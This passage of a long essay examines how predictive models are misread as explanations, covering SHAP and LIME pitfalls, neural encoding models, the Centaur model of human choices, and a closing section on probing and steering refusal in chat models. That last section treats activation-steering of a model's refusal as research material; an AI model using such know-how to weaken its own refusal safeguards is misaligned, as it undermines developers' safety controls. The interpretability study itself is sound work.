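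This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks that predictors understand nothing, but it does not make predictive success a reliable sign of explanation. A stenographer could compress the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets by writing them in shorthand, using patterns in the notation and learning nothing about the sky, whereas Kepler compressed the same records by finding ellipses. Because quite different structures can compress the same data, Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "shadow" of comprehension and deny that the two are identical. To find out which structure a system has learned, they would look at how it handles unfamiliar cases and what-if questions, and at whether its mistakes follow a pattern. The orbit transformer does badly on such tests, so here the compression view and the sharper division lead to much the same verdict.

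A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow's length doesn't explain the height. A measure of description length can't detect this difference from a long list of pole heights and shadow lengths, all measured with the sun at the same angle, because either column can be calculated from the other and dropping either one saves the same amount. The data would also have to include what happened to the shadow when someone shortened a pole. Freeborn allows for this, since he does not claim that his conditions are enough for the kinds of scientific understanding that involve causes and mechanisms.

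## How readers turn a forecasting model into an explanation

A company's customer records, like the list of pole heights and shadow lengths, rarely show what happened when someone deliberately changed something. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues built an example of this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, written for the documentation of SHAP, a widely used tool for explaining a model's predictions. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription product and trained a model to predict who would renew, using XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

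The model had eight inputs, including each customer's discount, monthly usage and number of bug reports, and the company's ad spending on that customer. According to SHAP, the discount, ad spending and bug reports mattered most to the predictions. The predicted chance of renewal rose with the number of bugs a customer had reported and fell with the size of the discount, and both patterns looked odd.

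Dillon and colleagues knew why, because they had written the simulation. Each customer has a level of need for the product, which is not in the model's data. Customers who need the product more tend to use it more, so they run into more bugs. They are also more likely to report those bugs and to renew. In the simulation's code, each bug a customer runs into lowers the log-odds of renewal by about 0.02, while one more unit of need, roughly a standard deviation, directly raises them by 1.26. Reporting a bug has no effect. Discounts help slightly, but they look harmful because sales staff offer the largest ones to customers who seem least interested.

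A finance department can use this model as it is to forecast revenue, but a team that wants to keep more customers cannot. Dillon and colleagues illustrate the problem by asking the reader to imagine telling the head of engineering to add bugs so that more customers renew.

### What SHAP and LIME calculate

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for a given customer and its average prediction.

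Imagine an analyst who knows nothing about a customer and therefore expects the average prediction. She learns the customer's inputs one at a time, in random order, and notes how much each one changes the prediction she expects. An input's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the prediction she expects when she knows only the inputs in the set $S$, then the value for input $j$ is

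$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $j$. The values for all the inputs add up to the customer's prediction minus the average prediction.

The formula becomes very simple for a linear model, $f(x)=b_0+\sum_k b_k x_k$, whose inputs are independent of one another. The analyst's best guess for any input she hasn't yet learned is its average, $\bar x_k$. Learning $x_j$ therefore changes the expected prediction by the same amount whatever she already knows, and

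$$\phi_j=b_j\,(x_j-\bar x_j).$$

Suppose a linear model adds 4 percentage points to the predicted chance of renewal for each bug report, and the average customer has made two reports. For this input, a customer with five reports gets a score of +12, and a customer with none gets −8. The second score is negative because that customer has made fewer reports than average, not because reports lower the prediction. One more report would raise either customer's prediction by 4 points.

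Scores can also be negative because of how the inputs relate to each other. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives the example of predicting diabetes from a patient's blood sugar and how many carbohydrates the patient has just eaten. When blood sugar is high, a large, starchy breakfast gets a negative score because it accounts for the reading and makes diabetes a less likely cause. People know enough about diabetes not to conclude that such breakfasts prevent it. Other negative scores do reflect a real lowering effect, and readers can't tell the two kinds apart from the score alone.

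LIME, the other popular tool, dates from 2016. It makes up many cases similar to the one being explained, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the closest cases. The scores are the linear model's coefficients, so a LIME score is closer to a slope, meaning how much the prediction changes as the input changes. By default, though, LIME first sorts each numerical input into one of four ranges, which loses some of this information.

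### From the model to the customers

Suppose an analyst says that bug reports raised a customer's predicted chance of renewal. A colleague's summary says that bug reports drive renewal, and a manager who reads it decides to encourage customers to file them. The wording changed only a little at each step, but a claim about the model became a claim about customers and then a plan.

| Claim | How to check it | True in the simulation? |
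|---|---|---|
| The model gives a higher chance of renewal to customers with more bug reports | Run the model | Yes |
| Customers who report more bugs renew more often | Look at customer records | Yes |
| Reporting a bug makes a customer more likely to renew | Run an experiment, or make causal assumptions | No |
| Encouraging bug reports will increase renewals | The same | No |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims of this kind from published applied papers. Some authors wrote that one input was more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". Others wrote that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. The second claim is wrong even as a description of the model. The customer with no bug reports has a score of −8, but one more report would raise her prediction by 4.

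The finding about advertising is less likely to make people stop and think than the strange one about bug reports, because most managers would readily believe that advertising keeps customers. In the simulation, ads have no effect on renewal, but the company spends more on advertising to heavy users and customers with a recent upgrade, who are more likely to renew anyway. Ad spending combines information about usage and upgrades in one number, so the model uses it as a substitute for both. Dillon and colleagues point out that a company could easily discover its mistake only after spending the money.

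Statistical methods designed for causal questions can fix some of these errors. Dillon and colleagues used one called double machine learning to estimate the effect of ads on renewal. It predicts both ad spending and renewal from the other inputs, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are correlated. They correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). But the same method gave a large negative effect for discounts, because the data did not include customers' need for the product. To estimate that effect correctly, the company would have to do something like offer discounts at random.

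The naive reading is sometimes correct. In the simulation, the health of the regional economy affects renewal and is unrelated to the other inputs and to need, so its SHAP pattern closely matches its true effect. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to make this happen more often by using the PC algorithm to infer from the data which inputs affect which, and adjusting the scores accordingly. However, the PC algorithm assumes that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones, and need is unmeasured and influences several.

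### Advice for a friend who wants a raise

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether ordinary people make this mistake. They asked 93 people to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary, about nine features: an advanced degree, working in the private or public sector, hours of sleep, a smart watch, an office plant, expensive haircuts, expensive clothes, regular skiing trips and a rented penthouse.

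One group heard nothing about AI. Another group was told that an AI system used these features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also saw a counterfactual explanation for each feature, which stated a change that would have led to a different prediction. For example, they read that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Tešić and Hahn made up both the system and its explanations.

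Participants rated, from 0 to 100, whether they would expect people with each feature to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of earning more. The prediction alone made no significant difference to their recommendations (p = 0.74), but adding the explanations raised them (p < 0.001). The explanations did not significantly change how well people thought the features predicted salary (p = 0.36), so the change in advice does not seem to come from a stronger belief in the correlation. The differences came from seven of the features; recommendations for the other two, the degree and the sector, did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because they were already high.

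The effect was small, and Tešić and Hahn thought the experiment had too few participants to measure it reliably. They repeated the experiment with 271 people, about half of whom also saw a warning. Those who saw both explanations and the warning read that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with salary may not cause it, and that the explanations were about these correlations too.

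Without the warning, the explanations again raised recommendations. Among people who saw explanations, the warning lowered recommendations significantly (p = 0.01), to about the level of people who saw only a prediction. But in this experiment the prediction alone also raised recommendations compared with hearing nothing about AI (p = 0.02), and the warning made no significant difference to people who saw only a prediction. The warning therefore seems to have removed the extra effect of the explanations, but not necessarily the whole effect of introducing an AI system.

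The explanations may have had this effect because they gave people more information about the system or because they sounded more causal, and the experiment does not show which. People who saw only a prediction read that they did not know how important each factor was to the system, while people who saw explanations learned that each factor on its own would have changed the prediction. Giving another group the same information as a plain statement about correlations could have helped separate these possibilities. People might also recommend an office plant without believing that plants raise salaries, because a plant is cheap and might be worth a try.

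No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations and did not confirm earlier findings that the ordinary kind, which names a single changed value, improves people's understanding and trust. The study did not examine people's beliefs about causes, but it is a reason for some caution about results in this area.

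### Conclusions in published research

Professional researchers also turn forecasting models into explanations. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. Of these, 63 (42%) drew conclusions about the data and not just about the model, and another 15% had ambiguous wording. Some, for instance, claimed to have found what actually drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan their services accordingly. The problem was about as common in the better journals, which published about 73% of all the papers and 76% of the 63.

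The 42% is the share of papers that make claims about how an outcome varies with an input, which Ragodos and colleagues treat as descriptive rather than causal unless further assumptions hold. A paper that used SHAP to conclude only that customers who report more bugs tend to renew would presumably count, and in the renewal example that conclusion is true. But many of the sentences they quote go further and recommend raising an input to raise the outcome.

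Ragodos and colleagues tested how misleading the scores could be by simulating 5,000 loan applications that a known linear rule approved or rejected. They then trained a neural network that got 86% of new cases right. One applicant, John, is married and has made no late payments. SHAP gave his late-payment record the largest positive score and his marriage the largest negative one. Anyone who read these scores as effects would think that late payments help an application and marriage hurts it, which is the opposite of the true rule.

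These two errors have different sources. The formula gives John a positive score for late payments because they have a negative effect and he had none, while the average applicant had about 12. By the same formula, his marriage should have had a positive score too. The network had probably learned something other than the true rule, perhaps because married applicants were more likely to have a cosigner, which also helped.

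Ragodos and colleagues then ran the test on 100 simpler datasets, with independent inputs and no noise. With more than about 20 inputs, SHAP scores generally matched the sign of the true effect less than half the time, and LIME scores matched it about half the time. For SHAP, this is close to what the formula implies. About half of all cases are below average on any input that varies symmetrically, so even perfect SHAP scores for a perfect linear model would match the sign of the effect only half the time. The result is a good reason not to read a single score as an effect, but it does not show that SHAP misdescribed the models.

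Ragodos and colleagues got more informative results when they corrected for this by dividing each score by $x_j-\bar x_j$, which recovers something like the coefficient. In the loan simulation, the correction raised the correlation between SHAP's ranking of the inputs and the true ranking from near 0 to about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Even for a network with almost perfect predictions, the corrected scores sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong. They attribute this partly to the many different models that can predict equally well, since a faithful description of one model may still describe the data poorly. Explaining a simpler network with nearly the same accuracy helped somewhat, as did averaging LIME's scores over several runs or several networks.

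None of these corrections would help with the bug reports. Dividing the scores this way would give a positive slope. That slope would correctly describe the model and which customers renew, but it would still be wrong about how reporting a bug affects renewal. The loan data contained every input that mattered to the decision, but real business data often leave some out.

### Job counsellors and college graduates

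Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied professionals using these scores at work. Counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union had to judge each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. All counsellors in the experiment saw a model's risk score. The 79 counsellors in three job centres also saw the six features SHAP identified as most important to that score, while the 77 in three other centres did not.

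The model tended to rate college graduates as higher risk. The counsellors seem to have believed the opposite, since those without SHAP tended to lower the model's rating for graduates. Wan and colleagues looked at 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk. When college education was among the features shown, the accuracy of the counsellors' final assessments fell by about 10 percentage points, in addition to a small drop from seeing any explanation.

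Most of the damage came when counsellors overruled the model, which usually made the assessment worse. Without SHAP, overruling did much less harm in the cases where the explanation would have listed college education. Seeing the explanation removed more than half of that advantage. Counsellors who saw college education listed also became more confident when they kept the model's rating and less confident when they changed it.

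Wan and colleagues think the display drew the counsellors' attention to the one feature they disagreed with, leading them to give it too much causal weight and neglect the others. That is plausible, but the experiment measured accuracy and confidence, not what the counsellors believed about causes. It also randomised only six job centres, so differences in how the centres handled graduates could account for some of the result.

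### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works until somebody asks them to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people using SHAP. They showed participants a table of loan requests, coloured by each input's SHAP score, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood the model. Participants then wrote down how they thought it worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results, rating their understanding again after each step.

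By the end, 63% of the 40 people in a supervised session and 72% of the 107 people online had lowered their rating. On average, they had answered fewer than three of the eight questions correctly, and guessing would have got about two. Online, the average rating was 4.33 before anyone saw an explanation. The SHAP colours raised it to 4.75, but by the end it had fallen to 3.64.

Almost all of the online drop came after people saw their results, and anyone might lose confidence after getting most of the questions wrong. In the classic illusion, the drop comes earlier, when people try to explain and find that they can't. That happened in the supervised sessions, where the average fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after the writing task, but this evidence comes from only 40 people.

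*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studies what people infer from a SHAP chart and whether a chatbot can correct their mistakes. In interviews with nine people about a model for credit-card limits, several took a negative score to mean that the input should go up. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and needed to increase. Showing people two other kinds of explanation alongside the chart did not reliably help, and some people used the extra charts to confirm what they already thought.

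Xuan and colleagues then ran an online study with 316 people, half of whom saw SHAP charts. Those who had only the chart and a short note on what it showed recognised 28.7% of the questions it could not answer. This rose to 49.7% for people who had first practised with a chatbot that pointed out the chart's limits, and to 65.7% when the chatbot also gave them an explanation that answered their question. Nobody had the chatbot during the test. The people who had used one also did better on questions the chart could answer, so they had not just learned to reply "cannot tell" every time. However, they spent about six minutes longer on the study, which may account for part of the gain.

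These questions were about how the model behaves, so a person could answer all of them correctly and still believe that reporting bugs makes customers renew. A chatbot of this kind would also need to warn people about the difference between the model and the world.

### Why people make the slide

The most direct evidence for an effect of causal wording comes from Tešić and Hahn's two experiments, although the extra information in their explanations may have contributed. Prior beliefs also matter, since the counsellors' accuracy fell when the display contained a feature they disagreed with. In Dillon's simulation, the imaginary analysts asked their colleagues about the surprising pattern for bug reports, but would not have questioned the equally false one for ad spending. People probably check surprising claims more carefully than plausible ones, but none of these experiments tested that for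 causal claims drawn from SHAP.

Both Chromik's and Xuan's participants read more into a simple display than it contained. Simplicity is often blamed for this, but neither study compared simple displays with more detailed ones, so neither shows that it was the cause. Xuan's results do suggest that a plain chart can mislead because readers may not notice that anything is missing. People who used the chatbot that only pointed out the limits rated the SHAP chart as less detailed than did people who saw the chart alone.

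The evidence on research incentives consists mainly of the reasons authors give for their choice of method. Ragodos and colleagues found that many authors chose SHAP over ordinary regression because the underlying models automatically handle curved relationships and interactions between inputs. One team drew its conclusions about bike sharing from an XGBoost model instead of a linear regression because XGBoost predicted better. That is not a safe reason, because a wrong model can predict better than the correct one, as Shmueli showed with an example. A count of published papers cannot show whether journals reward bold claims from SHAP.

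### Debugging and hypotheses

A defender of SHAP can reply that these problems come from how people use the scores. Lundberg and Lee designed SHAP to explain models, and an engineer needs to know which inputs a model depends on, whether or not those inputs cause the outcome. Suppose the company adds a button that makes bugs much easier to report. Customers would report more bugs without needing the product any more than before, and the renewal forecasts would become too high. An engineer who had seen from the SHAP plot that the model relies on bug reports could anticipate this.

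The scores can also suggest hypotheses. The odd pattern for bug reports led to a conversation about which customers value the product, which led to the real cause. Ragodos and colleagues recommend this use, as long as researchers then test the hypothesis by other means. They cite a study of restaurant survival by Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find promising features and then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose.

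Both uses depend on the scores describing the model accurately, which is not guaranteed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for features inside a neural network with the measured effects of intervening on those features. In one set of tests, SHAP and two other attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another (correlations between 0.42 and 0.80) but corresponded poorly with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that their scores are accurate. The study also concluded that attribution is more reliable for showing that a feature has some influence than for showing that it has none.

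An engineer who doubts a score for the renewal forecaster can rerun the model with different inputs in a few seconds. Finding out how bug reports affect customers would take an experiment, such as giving the new button to a random half of them and waiting to see who renews.

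## Models that forecast brain activity and human choices

Neuroscientists are better placed than the subscription company, because they can choose what an animal sees and record how its neurons respond. They use such recordings to build encoding models, which predict neural activity from something else, such as a picture on a screen:

$$\text{neural response} = f(\text{external state}).$$

For neurons involved in movement, the "external state" is the movement the animal intends to make. A decoding model, or decoder, works in the opposite direction, using recorded activity to estimate what someone saw or how they intend to move.

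Decoders can help people who are paralysed. Electrodes in the primary motor cortex, a region involved in voluntary movement, pick up the firing of neurons, and a decoder turns it into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. The population vector algorithm, which Georgopoulos and colleagues published in 1986, does this with simple arithmetic. It assumes that each neuron fires most for one preferred direction of movement, and that its firing falls off with the cosine of the angle from that direction. The decoder then adds up the preferred directions, giving more weight to neurons that are firing well above their average:

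$$\vec d=\sum_i (r_i-\bar r_i)\,\vec p_i,$$

where $r_i$ is a neuron's firing rate, $\bar r_i$ is its average rate and $\vec p_i$ is an arrow of length one in its preferred direction.

Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and someone wants to move diagonally, up and to the right. The "right" and "up" neurons fire above average, the other two fire equally far below it, and the sum points at exactly 45 degrees. With a second neuron that prefers right, the sum points at 34 degrees instead. The method therefore works best when preferred directions are evenly spread, but they are unevenly spread in the motor cortex.

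Researchers nevertheless used this decoder for nearly three decades. Chirimuuta (2020) notes in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* that the bias from unevenly spread directions does less harm when the decoder runs in real time. A person who sees the cursor drifting to one side can aim a little to the other. A decoder can move a prosthetic limb without describing how the brain produces movement, as long as neural activity correlates with the intended movement reliably enough for the user to correct the remaining errors. Neuroscientists still disagree about what neurons in the motor cortex represent, and some think these neurons represent nothing.

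### Better forecasts, less understanding

Chirimuuta, a philosopher of science, uses the later history of these models to argue that there is a trade-off between predictive accuracy and understanding. The next generation of motor decoders used the Kalman filter, which combines each new reading with a prediction based on the movement so far. This smooths out jitter, but the modeled relationship between firing and movement is still linear. Krishna Shenoy's group then trained a recurrent neural network (one with feedback loops) to predict movement from neural activity, without assuming anything about what the neurons encode. The network was faster and more accurate than the best Kalman filter and was less affected by day-to-day changes in the neurons.

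Models of vision changed in a similar way. In the early models, a cell adds up the light falling on the excitatory parts of its receptive field, the patch of the scene it responds to, and subtracts the light falling on the inhibitory parts. These models predict responses to dots and bars fairly well but fail on natural images. Later models added inhibition between neurons but still fell short. Convolutional networks, the type used in modern image recognition, did much better. McIntosh and colleagues trained one on the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of moving images. Even when they trained it only on white noise, like the snow on an untuned television, it predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well.

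These networks lack what the philosopher Henk de Regt calls intelligibility. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Anyone who knows the early visual model can say that more light on the excitatory part will make the cell fire more, but they have to run the network to find out what it predicts.

Chirimuuta traces the difference to four features of the early models: they can be drawn as wiring diagrams, they rest on stated assumptions about the neural code, they are roughly linear, and their equations are explicit. She does not think better tools for analysing networks will remove the trade-off, because the function a neuron computes is complicated and any close approximation of it will be complicated too. Even written out in full, the network's equation would have too many terms for a person to see the effect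 of changing one. She expects the same trade-off in other fields that study complex systems and need predictions outside the laboratory, but not in all of science.

The networks can predict how a cell would have responded to a different image. Because experimenters choose the images, this is a prediction about an intervention, which the renewal model could not reliably make. Chirimuuta leaves open whether that is enough for an explanation in Woodward's sense. She objects that the networks don't explain why the cell computes this function and not another. The early visual models came with an explanation, which was that the function encodes visual information efficiently. Some neuroscientists have proposed redefining understanding as the ability to predict and control the brain, but under that definition, understanding a cell would not require knowing why it computes its function.

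### Can a false model give understanding?

On Chirimuuta's account, the models that give scientists the most understanding are less accurate. A model that copied the brain in full would be as hard to follow as the brain, so she thinks understanding has to come from simplified and partly false models. Philosophers call this a non-factive view of understanding. Others, including Kareem Khalifa, hold that understanding something means having a true, or at least approximately true, explanation of it. They would object that a false model of the visual cortex can only make people feel that they understand it.

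Someone who thinks understanding requires truth could accept both of her case studies. The early visual model is nearly right about dots and bars, and its excitatory and inhibitory regions are real. Perhaps scientists understand only what the model gets right, and its false parts add nothing. The assumption that preferred directions are evenly spread simplified the decoder's arithmetic, but it is hard to name anything it helped people understand about the motor cortex. The case studies show that false models can be easier to grasp and still useful, but they don't show that the falsehoods themselves contribute to understanding.

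### Centaur

Cognitive psychologists have traditionally written a small model for each kind of task, such as choosing between gambles or remembering a list. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict behaviour across all these tasks with one model, Centaur. They built a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each person's session as text. For one experiment, the text explains that the participant must choose repeatedly between slot machines B and C, then lists each choice and the points it won or lost. The team fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' choices by training added weights, equal in number to 0.15% of the model's original weights.

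They scored it by negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\ln p$ over choices, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. The first row of the table shows scores for the 10% of participants whose data the team held back. The other rows show scores for experiments that were not in Psych-101.

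| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines, three instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which the team had one to compare. Its activations also predicted brain activity better than Llama's did in scans of 94 people doing one of the tasks, so Centaur can also be used as part of an encoding model.

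Binz and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a unified theory of cognition and say the next step is to turn the model into such a theory. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that Binz and colleagues made a stronger claim in an earlier draft, calling Centaur the first true unified model of cognition. The announcement from Binz's institute, titled *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, was also bolder than the published paper.

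### Behaviour outside the training data

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that nobody had tested Centaur severely, that it lacks the basic limits of human minds, and that predicting behaviour is not explaining it. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Cathleen O'Grady's (2025) news report for *Science*, says that in their tests Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly recall about seven, and that the team could prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one but works quite differently inside.

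Nobody needs Centaur to forecast how people would do with 256 digits, but a theory of memory should predict what would happen with a much longer list, and even a crude theory with a fixed capacity gets this right. Orr and colleagues argue that no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, whereas Centaur's method would probably fit such data just as well if trained on them. Its success with human data therefore reveals little about why human memory works as it does. Orr and colleagues and *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) also doubt that Centaur is general in the way its makers suggest, since all it does in each of the 160 experiments is continue a text.

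*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Centaur behaves like a person when it makes the choices itself. Suppose a person picks one slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the other one 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets 98 of the 99 predictions after the first choice right, but it would never switch machines if it played on its own.

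In this version of the game, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted choices in the game better than Llama did. But when the models generated their own choices, Centaur shifted only weakly to the other machine after the swap, and in some runs it never shifted. Llama's choices were closer to the target pattern. That pattern came from a standard learning model rather than from people, so this is indirect evidence about human behaviour.

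They used human data for a second game, in which players have either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on the same game and reported that it explored about as much as people did and scored about as many points (54.1 on average, against 52.8 for people). The two reports conflict on exploration, but not necessarily on scores, because a player can match people's average score without matching how their choices change over the game.

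The third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101. Players must work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. The specialised model had an advantage because the team fitted it to data from 80% of the participants in the same experiment.

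### Shortcuts

Another group of critics thinks that Centaur predicts well for the wrong reasons. People's choices in an experiment are often repetitive, so a model might do well by continuing the pattern of key presses without using any information about the task. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text Centaur received in the four tasks on which it did best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always answer "J", or kept only the list of keys pressed.

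Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks both without instructions and with false ones, and on two tasks with only the keys. Liu and Ding conclude that it does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But they also report that it did significantly better with the original text in every case, so it was using some of what they removed.

The false instruction is weaker evidence than it seems. Binz's team trained Centaur to predict what participants do, not to follow instructions, and the rest of the text showed participants pressing other keys. A sensible human forecaster would also have ignored the instruction. The results with only the keys are stronger evidence, because the model could base its predictions only on earlier choices.

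In a broader test, reported in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. Across 27 experiments, they replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they got with generic placeholders, but kept the choices. By Oh and Gobet's measure, this removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned, and it made their predictions worse than chance. Earlier choices alone therefore cannot explain how well such models predict. But some of the drop may have come from how unusual the edited text was, because a model that only lacked information could still have predicted at chance.

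In the test on new participants, models with about a billion weights or fewer could match one with 70 billion. New experiments were much harder to predict. On 18 of them, only three of the fourteen models predicted better than the best model not trained on Psych-101. Oh and Gobet did not run this test on a model of Centaur's size, and larger models did better.

In *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (Live Science, 2026), Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in the research, said that "the broader programme is not refuted" by Liu and Ding's four tasks, but that the tasks had shifted the burden of proof. Binz and colleagues did not respond to Live Science's questions before publication.

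### A yardstick for readable theories

The best defence of Centaur is that it can help improve psychologists' theories, whether or not it works like a mind. If a black box predicts people's choices much better than a theory does, the theory is missing something predictable, and researchers can look for it in the cases where the two disagree. This method is called scientific regret minimisation. It usually needs a very large dataset for each task, but Binz and colleagues used Centaur as the black box for an experiment with fewer than 100 participants.

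Participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each one positively. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The original study considered three strategies: adding up the ratings with more weight for better experts, counting all experts equally, and following the best expert who prefers one product to the other. It favoured the weighted sum.

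Binz and colleagues first gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in writing, and asked it to explain the choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and turn to the best expert only to break a tie. The team wrote this rule as a formal model and compared it with the others using the Akaike information criterion,

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L,$$

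where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $L$ is the probability the model gives to the data. Lower is better. The new rule beat all three original strategies but scored 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. (Centaur's score evidently leaves its billions of weights out of $k$.)

They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. Suppose the 90% and 60% experts like product A, and everyone except the 90% expert likes product B. B wins by three ratings to two, so the rule picks B. B also wins, by 2.1 to 1.5, if you add up the reliabilities of the experts who like each product. Yet people had chosen A. In all the choices the team found this way, people sided with a better expert against the majority. The team replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of counting ratings and following the best expert. The resulting model scored 71.7, slightly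 better than Centaur, and a person can still read it.

The readable model now includes a claim about people that was not in the original study, and psychologists can test it by varying how strongly the best expert's rating conflicts with the majority's. Researchers used Centaur to show that these choices were not just noise, then came up with the weighted average themselves by looking at the examples.

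Other black boxes have been useful in the same way. Oh and Gobet report that Kuperwajs and colleagues trained a network on 82.8 million moves in the game 4-in-a-row and used it to find systematic failures in a model of how people plan. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes a follow-up to the Centaur work that keeps refining a readable model of a task until it predicts nearly as well as Centaur. In a rival approach, GeCCo, a language model writes readable cognitive models as code, and Oh and Gobet report that these matched or beat both Centaur and the best handmade models. These results suggest that Chirimuuta's trade-off is weaker for choices in simple laboratory tasks than for neurons responding to natural scenes, which fits her view of where it should apply.

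Oh and Gobet recommend using models like Centaur to estimate the noise ceiling, meaning the best prediction anyone could make given the randomness in people's behaviour. A good predictor shows only that behaviour is at least this predictable, and the true ceiling may be higher, since the product model scored slightly better. The dispute about shortcuts also matters here, because if a black box gains its advantage from people's habit of pressing the same key, a theory of how they weigh expert advice could predict less accurately without being wrong about expert advice.

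The product experiment was also one of the 160 in Psych-101, so Centaur had already been trained on other people making the same kind of choice. Oh and Gobet trust estimates from such models for the kinds of experiment in the training data, but consider them unvalidated for other kinds. A psychologist with a new kind of task would first have to check that the model predicts behavior in that task well.

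## Refusal in chat models: detecting, steering and explaining it

A chat model will usually refuse to help with a burglary. Developers train models to do this, and researchers have studied refusal closely because it matters for safety and is easy to recognise in a reply.

People describe the results in similar ways. They may say that a probe can detect refusal from the activations, that pushing the activations in some direction makes the model refuse, or that the model has a refusal variable. Good evidence for one of these claims can leave the others unsettled.

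### Reading refusal off the activations

To build a probe, a researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and records the activations at one layer, often at the last token before the reply. Call this list of numbers $h$. A linear probe turns it into a probability:

$$P(\text{refusal}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Here $w$ contains one weight for each activation and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts them until refused prompts get probabilities near 1 and the rest get probabilities near 0. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it.

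Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They say that if a probe on one layer's activations predicts refusal well on new prompts, we may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer may encode something else that affects both those activations and the refusal.

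A small example shows how a probe can predict refusal from information the model never uses to produce it. Suppose a layer has only two activations. One tracks how harmful the request seems, and later layers use it, along with other things, to determine whether the model refuses. The other tracks whether the request is phrased as a command and has no effect on refusal. In the researcher's prompts, however, the harmful requests are mostly commands and the harmless ones mostly questions. Both activations average +1 for refused prompts and −1 for the others. The harm activation is noisier, with a standard deviation of 1 against 0.5, and the noise in the two is unrelated.

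With plenty of data, a probe weights each number by the gap between the two averages divided by the variance. That gives $2/1$ for harm and $2/0.25$ for phrasing, a ratio of 1 to 4. This probe classifies about 99% of prompts correctly. A probe using only the phrasing number would get 98%, and one using only the harm number would get 84%. Someone choosing between the two numbers by accuracy would therefore pick phrasing, which plays no part in refusal.

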